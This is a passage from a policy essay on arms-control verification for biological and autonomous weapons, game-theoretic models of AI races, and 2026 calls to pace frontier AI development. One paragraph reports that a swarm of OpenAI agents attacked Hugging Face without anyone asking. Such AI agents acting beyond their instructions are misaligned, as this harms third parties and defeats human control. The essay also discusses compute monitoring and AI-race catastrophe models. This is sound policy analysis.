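Many scientists dislike such restrictions because open data saves lives in an epidemic. Chinese researchers published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January 2020, and vaccine developers began work within days. An approval process of even a few weeks would have delayed their work. This is a strong argument against restricting the genomes of viruses that are already spreading, but a weaker one against restricting a few experimental datasets about how a virus might become more dangerous, particularly if officials could release them quickly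 in an emergency.

Critics also point out that much sensitive data is already public and has been copied worldwide. Restricting new data would not remove what existing models have already learned, though it might slow further improvement. Deciding what to restrict is harder, because it requires predicting what future models could learn from a dataset that looks harmless today. If officials are cautious, they will place more data in the top levels, which will slow ordinary research.

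Access rules could also be unfair to scientists in poorer countries, who often supply the samples but may lack the secure computers and paperwork that a rich university can provide. If they lost access to data from their own outbreaks, they would have good reason to stop sharing it. A workable system would need to give them free secure access, a quick decision and a way to appeal. The US National Institutes of Health already controls access to some human genetic data to protect patients' privacy, so administering such a system is feasible, although researchers complain about the delays.

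## Could anyone check that the rules are being kept?

Governments cannot look inside another country's weapons or laboratories as easily as a database can record who opens a restricted file. Verification, or checking whether a party is keeping a rule, works best on large objects that inspectors can count. But whether a weapon breaks a rule on autonomy depends on its software, and whether biological work breaks the ban on biological weapons depends on its purpose. Outsiders could catch some violations of either rule, mostly after they happen. Older treaties suggest that compliance depends less on inspections than on how much governments want the weapon.

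### Two identical drones

Suppose an inspector at an air base sees two drones with the same cameras, chips and warheads. When they find a vehicle, one waits for an operator to approve the attack and the other attacks without waiting. They differ only in a software setting. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, points out that armed forces would consider an inspection of that software much too intrusive. Even if they allowed it, they could quickly upload a different version afterwards.

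Inspectors have had to distinguish identical-looking weapons before. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. A software setting emits no comparable signal. Researchers are developing methods to work out what happens inside neural networks, but Fujimoto and Benz say these can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

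A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and weapon mounts. But about 40 countries had armed drones by 2024, and Altmann doesn't expect those countries to give them up soon. The expert group's elements would be harder to check than either ban. They allow some autonomous attacks, so an inspector would also need to know what the commander had ordered.

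Biology has a similar problem, because a tank that grows cells for a vaccine can also grow a dangerous organism, and the same training prepares a scientist for both kinds of work. An inspector who finds such an organism in a freezer still has to work out why it is there. Counting stocks doesn't settle this, since a state could keep a small sample and grow more when it wanted a weapon. A biological design tool is even harder to find, because it is a file that anyone with access can copy.

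### What happened under four older treaties

The BWC has no inspections, and the Soviet Union took advantage of this. Although it was one of the treaty's three official sponsors, it expanded a secret weapons programme in the 1970s behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 a leak from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

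Governments then spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the BWC. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets, and the talks collapsed. In 2022, members set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates had agreed 93.5% of the group's draft report, formally or informally, by the end of August. But the United States had questioned the words "legally-binding" in the part on verification, and Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The last session is due on 7–11 December. Even if members agree on the draft, it would only set up another group to discuss verification.

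The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the inspections that the BWC lacks. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories, and the OPCW, an international organisation in The Hague, sends inspectors. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes. But international investigators found that Syria, which joined in 2013 and gave up some 1,300 tonnes, then used chemical weapons again. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its last declared stocks. The next year a former Russian spy was poisoned with a nerve agent in England, and Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that Britain is still adding Russian scientists to its sanctions list over that attack and the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Inspectors can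 monitor large declared stocks, but they are unlikely to find a few grams that a government has hidden.

States banned blinding lasers in 1995 but did not provide for inspections. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) lists this among the bans that states regularly respect even though nobody officially checks. Armies gave up little, because the ban covers lasers designed to blind people permanently and still allows lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs. Its good record is therefore weak evidence that armies would give up a weapon they really wanted.

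The landmine treaty shows that countries can abandon a ban when the weapon becomes useful to them again. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts 162 members, 157 of which report having no stocks, and more than 55 million destroyed mines. But Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states, which fear Russia, have left. They filed their notices between June and August 2025, and their withdrawals took effect six months later, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start making a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

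Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the country leaving is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow suspension. It has since made and used new mines, including types that drones drop. Better inspections would not have changed any of this, because the five governments left openly and Ukraine announced its suspension.

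| Treaty | Can outsiders recognise the banned item? | Military value | Inspections | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Rarely, because purpose decides | Low for most armies | None | A huge secret Soviet programme, but no wide spread |
| Chemical weapons | Large stocks yes, small amounts no | Low against protected troops | Yes | Declared stocks destroyed, but Syria used the weapons again |
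| Blinding lasers | Sometimes | Low | None | Mostly respected |
| Landmines | Yes | High on a threatened land border | None routinely | Huge stocks destroyed, then withdrawals and an open breach |

Four cases can't prove what causes compliance, but low military value fits the record best. Inspections of visible objects made it possible to prove that states had destroyed their stocks, but did not stop a government that wanted to keep or regain a weapon. All four weapons carry a stigma, which did not stop the Soviet Union or Syria, but both felt they had to lie about their programmes, and lying made the programmes harder to run and to defend.

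Autonomous weapons compare badly with all four, because outsiders can't recognise them and an army whose radio links are being jammed has a strong reason to want them. Biological weapons appeal less to most armies and carry a much stronger stigma, but they are almost as hard to detect.

### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way round the problem of the identical drones in 2013. It would leave the software alone and check afterwards whether a person had ordered each attack. The system would work in four steps:

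1. When an operator orders an attack, the control station saves the video the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and commander.
2. Software turns this record into a short code called a hash. Changing a single bit of the record would produce a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. A sealed device stores the code with the time and sends it to the drone, which keeps a copy and logs when it fires. If the copy is there and the order came first, the drone was in contact with the control station at the time.
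4. An international body collects the codes. Months later it asks for some of the original records, chosen at random or because of a suspicion, and checks that they still produce the same codes.

Inspectors could check even a large war by sampling attack records at random. If one recorded attack in 100 broke the rule, a sample of 300 records would include at least one violation about 95% of the time, whether the army had carried out 100,000 attacks or a million. The records would also show how long the operator looked at each target. One Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target suggested by Lavender, but no treaty yet sets a minimum time.

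The main weakness is that an army that cheats would not record its forbidden attacks. It could also keep some drones off the register, and if one exploded, too little might be left to show what had happened. Altmann suggests looking for indirect signs, such as reactions too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control. Jamming causes problems even for armies that follow the rules, because a drone that destroys itself must send its data back before it strikes, and in Ukraine the radio link often fails at that moment.

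The international body would normally hold only meaningless codes, so the risk to military secrets would be smaller than armed forces might expect. But the records it later requested would still reveal how good the cameras were and how operators worked. Altmann suggests waiting, perhaps for months, until the information no longer mattered to the fighting. He admits that nobody knows whether states would then hand the records over.

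The scheme also assumes a treaty that requires a person to order every attack. Under the expert group's elements, the station would have to seal the commander's order before launch, including its area, time limit and types of target, so that investigators could compare the order with what the drone hit. This looks feasible, but it would need development and testing, as Altmann says even the original version still does.

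### Sharing weapons reviews

States could also show one another the legal reviews that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. This would expose a government that had done no realistic testing, or had tested a weapon in the desert and planned to use it in a city, but not one that wrote a false report or used the weapon differently from how the review described.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that a defence ministry register each autonomous system and tie its review to the registered version, so that reviews stay current when software changes. An unapproved change would show up at the next check, and the system could lose its authorisation. This would help a ministry control its own weapons, but other governments would benefit only if they could see the register and trust that it was complete.

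An enemy who read a full review would learn what the weapon fails to recognise, and therefore how to disguise a tank. Governments will probably share detailed results only with close allies. They and their rivals could still exchange review methods and the standards a weapon has to meet, which would reveal much less and make careless procedures harder to defend.

### Watching large computing clusters

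Training a leading general-purpose AI model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so it is easier to notice than a drone's software. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check what these clusters of chips are doing. The chips could log their work, devices attached to the cables could copy the data passing between chips, and power meters could show whether a cluster was doing more than its owner had declared. The other three methods rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying.

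Together these methods could reveal an undeclared training run, or show that a company had skipped a required test for biological risk. But Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and many dangerous projects are smaller. Evo 2, the biological design tool, took roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A modern AI chip can realistically perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 500 chips could do that training in about four months. Adapting a published model, or training software to recognise vehicles, takes far less computing, so monitoring large clusters would miss most autonomous weapons.

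It would also be hard to see how people use a finished model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that if a government is determined to cheat, it may be difficult to check whether a model is helping to make weapons or whether its safety filters are running properly.

The devices would sit next to models, training data and code, which are some of the industry's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing the data in ways that reveal only whether the owner has kept the rule. They also warn that cheats could probably get round the technical methods until engineers solve several hard problems. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds that states will probably not accept checks as costly as those for nuclear weapons while they treat AI as a lower security priority.

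### People who report violations

Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use, because they need no new technology. An engineer knows whether a drone waits for approval, and a biologist may know what an experiment is really for. Gubrud and Altmann would make soldiers and citizens responsible for reporting violations. A treaty could also require its members to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

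A secret is harder to keep when more people share it. If each of 1,000 employees independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of speaking out in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 63%. With ten employees, it would be only 1%. Loyalty or fear can make real people much less likely to speak out. Biopreparat had a far larger staff and kept its secret from the public for about 15 years, though a defector did reveal what no inspector had found.

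A small terrorist group, or a unit of five programmers who can switch on a drone's autonomous mode, would be much harder to catch this way. Whistleblowers can also be mistaken, or disclose more secrets than they need to report a violation. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend narrow, non-public programmes in which employees report to an agreed body rather than to the press.

Someone must be able to investigate reports of violations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would use tips and members' intelligence to decide where to send inspectors at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such "challenge inspections", but no member asked for one in the treaty's first 25 years, even while Syria was using chemical weapons. Governments evidently hesitate to formally accuse another state when inspectors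 might find nothing.

### Trump's offer to check the BWC with AI

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called the announcement unexpected. The United States had shown little interest in verifying the treaty since 2001.

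Very little has followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, written by a specialist who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, found no document that explained the plan. The United States did not submit a paper on it to the working group that December. Instead, under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno told a lunchtime event on the 15th that AI could perhaps help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and trace the source of an attack. He mentioned verification again at the end, but did not connect it with AI. The White House has also lost much of the staff who might have developed the idea. Its biosecurity team had about 30 people under President Biden, but by August 2026 it relied on a handful, according to UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, which summarises a Washington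 Post article.

A real system might compare a country's declarations with its scientific papers, purchases and satellite images. It could detect that a supposed vaccine laboratory had stopped publishing while buying much more equipment. It would miss a programme that bought nothing unusual, and it would produce many false alarms because illegal programmes are rare. Suppose the world has 10,000 relevant laboratories, five of them working on weapons, and the system catches four of the five while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would flag about 104 laboratories, about 100 of them innocent.

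Someone would then have to visit them, and the BWC gives nobody the power to do so. The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly argues that AI can't create a verification system the members haven't agreed to. AI could still help them compare the information they already share. The software would work better with more data from governments, but that data could reveal a company's unpatented drugs or the gaps in a country's defences against disease. Russia and China would also have little reason to trust software built in the United States unless their own experts could examine it.

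### Finding out who was responsible

Treaty inspectors deal with governments, and terrorist groups do not declare their weapons programs. Japan had joined the BWC, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo still tried to make biological weapons there in the early 1990s. Its attempts failed, and the police learned of them only after the cult had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Controls on DNA orders and materials are more useful against such groups than treaty inspections.

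Investigators of a biological attack must first establish that the outbreak was deliberate. People may fall ill days after exposure and in different cities, and the outbreak may look natural at first. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI had the envelopes and some of the anthrax, but took almost seven years to name its suspect, who died before he could be tried. The US National Academies later concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from. Records of DNA orders might shorten a future investigation if the attacker had ordered from a supplier that kept them.

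The UN secretary-general can send experts to investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks, under procedures that are more than 35 years old. In October, Russia, China and 16 other countries asked for a review of these procedures, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Modern genetic analysis is a good reason to update the procedures, but renegotiation could also weaken them.

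The lack of trusted investigators also harms innocent states. Russia has claimed since 2022 that the United States ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, which the United States and Ukraine both deny. In November 2022 the Security Council rejected Russia's proposal for an inquiry, with only Russia and China in favour. Russia keeps repeating the claim because the BWC has no routine inspections that could have disproved it.

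After a drone attack, investigators have to find out who launched the drone and whether a person or software chose the target. Wreckage can help with both, as it did at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. But armies, militias and criminals can all buy the same commercial parts, and an explosion may destroy the memory chip. Sealed records would show whether a person or software chose the target only if the attacker was a state that had agreed to keep them.

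Even when governments are confident about who was responsible, punishment is slow and limited. The EU's sanctions over chemical weapons cover 31 people and six organisations, and in October it extended their legal basis to 2031 (Інше ТВ, *ЄС продовжив санкційний механізм щодо застосування хімічної зброї до 2031 року*, 2026). Sanctions such as freezing a scientist's European bank account are unlikely to deter a government that has ordered an assassination.

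### What a treaty can do without reliable checks

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an agreement on using AI to make biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". If an agreement is worth having only when it catches most cheats, he is probably right for now. But treaties also influence governments that have no plans to cheat. CBW Events argues that the Biological Weapons Convention played a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread, even though it has no inspections. This is plausible but hard to prove, because most armies also had a practical reason to avoid the weapons, which they found slow and unpredictable.

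A ban also makes cheating harder. A government that breaks it has to hide the work from its own parliament, pay for cover stories and worry about defectors. Gubrud and Altmann expected a ban on autonomous weapons to have the same effect, because an army would need large-scale tests before it could rely on them, and such tests are hard to conceal. That argument is weaker now that armies can try out new drone software in combat, where one more attack hardly stands out.

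Under an unverified treaty, honest members may relax while others cheat, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments can reduce this danger by continuing to spy on one another and prepare their defences, and by choosing rules that a country could not win a war by secretly breaking. They can also use a treaty to put pressure on members that break it. Several members of the landmine treaty have formally objected to Ukraine's suspension of it, and Ukraine remains legally bound by the ban, but so far this has not stopped it from laying mines.

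## Would a country or company that held back lose the race?

Opponents of limits on AI often argue that whoever held back would fall behind, because rivals would not accept the same limits. This objection is strong when applied to an army that needs autonomous weapons in a war, or to a company acting alone. It is weaker for a developer that has a clear lead and spends a few more months on testing, and it hardly applies to biological weapons.

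### Two games that look alike

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, can state the objection precisely. Suppose countries A and B must each decide whether to hold back or race. In the tables below, 4 is a country's best outcome and 1 is its worst, with A's result first. In the prisoner's dilemma, each country would most like to race while the other holds back:

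| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, though each would have got 3 if both had held back.

The assurance game differs only in that the 3s and 4s change places:

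| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A would rather hold back if B does, perhaps because a race makes a disaster likely even for the winner. Once both hold back, neither has a reason to change. But the same is true once both race, because neither wants to be the only one to stop.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking a promise to hold back even if the other keeps it, so governments would need verification to catch cheating and penalties large enough to outweigh the gains. In an assurance game, each side needs only a good reason to believe that the other will hold back.

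However, A may need to be very confident that B will hold back before it does so itself. If the numbers in the second table measured how much A valued each outcome, A should hold back when it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. If holding back alone were worth −10 to A instead of 1, A would need to be more than 92% sure. A government that would prefer both sides to hold back may therefore still race because it fears the other side will.

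*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes the payoffs. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The paper argues that racing makes the rival more likely to race too, and that a country that races sacrifices safety for an advantage it may be overestimating. If that is right, racing may not be in a country's own interest.

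### How the danger changes the game

The payoffs depend partly on how likely a disaster is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives figures for a game in which each player either always works safely or always cuts corners. Two safe players earn 59 points each. If no disaster occurs, a player who cuts corners against a safe rival earns 121.6 points and the rival earns 5.4, while two players who cut corners earn 68 each. If a disaster occurs, a player who cut corners loses all its points.

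With a 30% risk of disaster, a player who cuts corners against a safe rival scores about 85 points on average, compared with 59 for working safely, so the players face a prisoner's dilemma. At 70%, cutting corners scores only about 36, and the same players are in an assurance game. The switch comes at 51.5%, and above 92.1% working safely is best whatever the rival does. These thresholds depend on the prizes in this game and don't measure how dangerous real AI is.

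Like an earlier model in *To regulate or not* (2019), the game also assumes that a disaster hurts only the player who caused it. This might fit a company whose product fails and ruins its reputation, but not an engineered epidemic, which would also reach countries that had been careful.

Economists disagree about whether players will race when they all share the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that they will, however large the catastrophe would be. A player that expects its rival to go ahead will suffer the disaster whether or not it waits, so the size of the disaster does not affect its decision.

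*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result because its players can watch and respond to each other. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, racing is stable but lasting joint restraint is not. When the danger is moderate, both are stable, as in the assurance game. When the danger is high, racing is no longer stable, even though each firm cares only about its own profits.

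Under their formulas, two equal firms would both be better off slowing to the speed of safety research if the yearly risk from racing exceeded the profit growth they would give up. Suppose profits grow at 20% a year when both race, and safety research moves at half of full speed. Slowing to that speed would mean giving up 10 percentage points of growth, so both firms would benefit if racing carried an effective risk of disaster above 10% a year. A firm that believed the risk was 1% would see no reason to slow down. Much of the disagreement over pacing AI is therefore about the size of the risk, which nobody can measure well.

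### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race is older and simpler. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and m. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

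A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0, the team does not mind who wins.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The safety level follows from weighing what a team would gain and lose by being slightly less careful:

1. If all the teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n.
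2. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This changes the result only if its capability was less than ε below that of its best rival, which has a probability of ε/m.
3. Each extra win is worth s × e. The team's own victory is worth s on average, and a rival's is worth s(1 − e). The expected gain is therefore ε × s × e/m.
4. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins now carry an extra risk of ε. The expected loss is ε/n.
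5. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, so s × e/m = 1/n, which gives s = m/(ne).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the full result is s = min(1, m/(ne)). This is the paper's formula, with m in place of µ. The table gives the risk of disaster for m = 1 and adds the two other cases that Armstrong and his co-authors solved.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
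|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first column, danger rises with the number of teams, because each team is then less likely to win and so loses less by taking risks. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger completely, but only while they don't know their capabilities. Once they do, a weak team may gamble to catch up, or a leader may cut corners because it can see a rival close behind.

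When every competitor has full information, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A bigger lead therefore allows the leader to choose more safety, which is an argument for the United States to slow China down by restricting its access to chips. But if the restrictions also increase enmity, they can do more harm than good. For example, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.6. If restrictions raised the lead to 0.4 but the enmity to 0.8, its safety level would fall to 0.5.

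### What the model leaves out

The percentages are not forecasts. Nobody has measured enmity between China and the United States on a scale from 0 to 1. The model assumes that safety only slows a team down, although a company whose AI kept breaking things would lose customers. It also assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other, and that the race has a single finishing line. An arms race in drones has no finishing line, because each side keeps copying and countering the other.

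The most serious omission from Armstrong and colleagues' model is time, because the teams choose only once and can't watch a rival, reward its restraint or respond if it speeds up. Knowledge is therefore dangerous in this model, since a team can use it only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can see its rival speeding up can respond before the rival has built a large lead, so knowledge helps. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while. Real developers change their plans often, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide to whether openness would help.

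### The calls to slow down in 2026

Many AI company employees now describe their situation as one of these games. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, said that each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that automation.

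The statement did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and some signatories doubted that deliberate pacing would work. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote that it would help to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Such common knowledge is useful in an assurance game, where people who would all prefer restraint may race because they don't know that the others feel the same, but it wouldn't help much in a prisoner's dilemma. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea of being able to slow development.

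In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

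His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on standards and a pace, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI soon promised to match it.

This is some evidence that companies reciprocate, but admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a product. Even that promise has been hard to keep. According to thezvi's early December blog reply, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies let evaluators in but do not give them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. OpenAI also did not hold back when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February.

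Amodei argued that any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed laws that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

In his reply, thezvi asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone who matters. This is a good test of which game a person thinks they are in. Someone who would pause only if all sides did may be in either game, and needs assurance or enforcement. Verification won't change the mind of a person who would rather continue even then, because rivals aren't their reason for continuing.

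A leader can also slow down a little and stay ahead. If an American company is a year ahead and spends three months on extra tests, it will still be nine months ahead even if its rivals never slow down. This is the strongest reply to the claim that any restraint means defeat, but it supports only a limited delay. The lead may be smaller than it looks, because rivals can steal models or train their own on a better model's answers. And if AI soon does most AI research, a few months could matter much more than they do now.

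### What Washington and Beijing have said

President Trump rejected the slowdown. He said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology ("SI", short for super intelligence, is the administration's name for AI). If he means this literally, he would rather race than have both countries slow down. His preferences would then be the obstacle, and an offer of Chinese restraint would not remove it.

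China's commerce ministry also dismissed Amodei's plan as a Cold War script, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. In his essay, Amodei had asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Beijing's suspicion is understandable. As it sees the plan, China would have to cooperate on safety while accepting limits designed to keep it behind. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to The Straits Times, suggests talking instead about the dangers both countries face. That might reduce hostility, but it would not settle the disagreement over chips.

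The two governments have nevertheless started to talk. On 25 September, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. According to the governments' statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and both countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither statement mentions a limit on what either country may build.

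Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before a trip to China in November that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims, which include sharing ways to test advanced models and keeping human judgement in control. After the trip, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. Such an agreement would cover much more than their governments' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions it. "Involved" is also a weak word, since it would cover an officer who approves a computer's target after a glance.

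A hotline and shared testing methods could still be useful. If an AI system built in one country accidentally attacked computers in the other, the first country's government could use the hotline to explain the accident before the other retaliated. Such measures suit an assurance game, where the main danger is misreading the other side. They would do little to stop a government that saw an advantage in cheating.

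### Military and commercial advantage are different things

Talk of "the AI race" conflates military advantage with commercial advantage. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead because AI could soon help governments repress their citizens and could alter the balance of power. These are serious reasons to worry about a Chinese lead, but they do not show that every delay to an American product weakens the country. If a company released its next chatbot three months late, it might lose some customers to rivals, but the US armed forces would have the same weapons as before.

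Slowing the development of the largest AI models would also do little to delay most autonomous weapons, because their software takes far less computing to train. It would set a military back more in intelligence analysis and cyber operations, where the most capable models are already useful. A government could reduce this setback by letting its own agencies use a model under close supervision while its public release was on hold.

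Commercial races are easier to regulate because a government can bind all the companies under it. If the law required every developer to test for biological risk before release, no American company would lose ground to another by testing. A law that covers everyone who sells in a market, as the EU's AI Act does, also stops foreign firms from gaining an advantage there by being less careful. Companies can't easily do the same by private agreement. Amodei says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, and competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and should not be trusted to set the race's speed.

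The objection that holding back means losing the race is strongest for military uses, because no government can impose rules on both the United States and China as it can on rival companies. An army whose drones are being jammed faces something close to a prisoner's dilemma over a ban on letting them choose their own targets. But an army loses little by testing its weapons properly and keeping nuclear launches under human control, even if its enemy does neither, so those rules don't create the same dilemma.

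American policy doesn't consistently treat AI as a military race either. The government restricts China's access to advanced chips but has licensed some sales, including of Nvidia's H200 processors, according to VOA. There may be good economic reasons for this, but an administration that allows such sales to its main rival can't convincingly argue that a few months of safety testing would put the country at too great a military disadvantage.

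### Why biological weapons are different

For most governments, giving up biological weapons is the better choice whatever their rivals do, partly because an epidemic can spread to the attacker's own troops and citizens. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union later violated the international ban on a huge scale, but the United States did not restart its programme, since it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and could work on vaccines and other defences. The Soviet case shows that some governments will still pursue these weapons. A few more might be tempted if AI made the weapons easier to control, although there is no public evidence that it has.

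This weakens the argument that safeguards on AI models would let China win the race. The United States does not want to make biological weapons, so it loses no military advantage if its companies' models refuse to help with them. Biologists who work on defences could have separate, supervised access, which would leave only commercial costs.

A company in another country could still undermine these safeguards by publishing an equally capable model without them. A terrorist could then use that model instead, and American restraint would protect fewer people. But no country would gain from this, because an epidemic started with that model could reach the country that published it. Beijing therefore has its own reasons to want such safeguards on Chinese models, which makes them a more promising subject for the new dialogue than a general slowdown.

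## What changes when technology firms pay for the race?

Private companies and their investors pay for most of today's AI, whereas governments paid for the atomic bomb and the Moon landings. Private funding makes some kinds of regulation harder, because a legislature can't stop the work by withholding money, and a company with huge computing bills loses a lot if it stops for long. But companies are easier to inspect and sue than a secret state programme, and firms that make weapons still need governments as customers.

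### How much they are spending

Capital spending is money spent on lasting assets, which for large technology firms now means mainly data centres and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending forecasts that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft give their shareholders. In January the four planned to spend about $640 billion in 2026. By the end of October the total had risen to between $720 billion and $740 billion.

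| Spending | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | About $2 billion, or $35 billion in today's money |
| Apollo programme | 1960–1973 | About $26 billion, or at least $260 billion in today's money |
| Pentagon's request for autonomous systems | Fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion |
| Capital spending by the four companies | 2026 (planned) | $720–740 billion |
| Anthropic's share listing | November 2026 | $81.3 billion |

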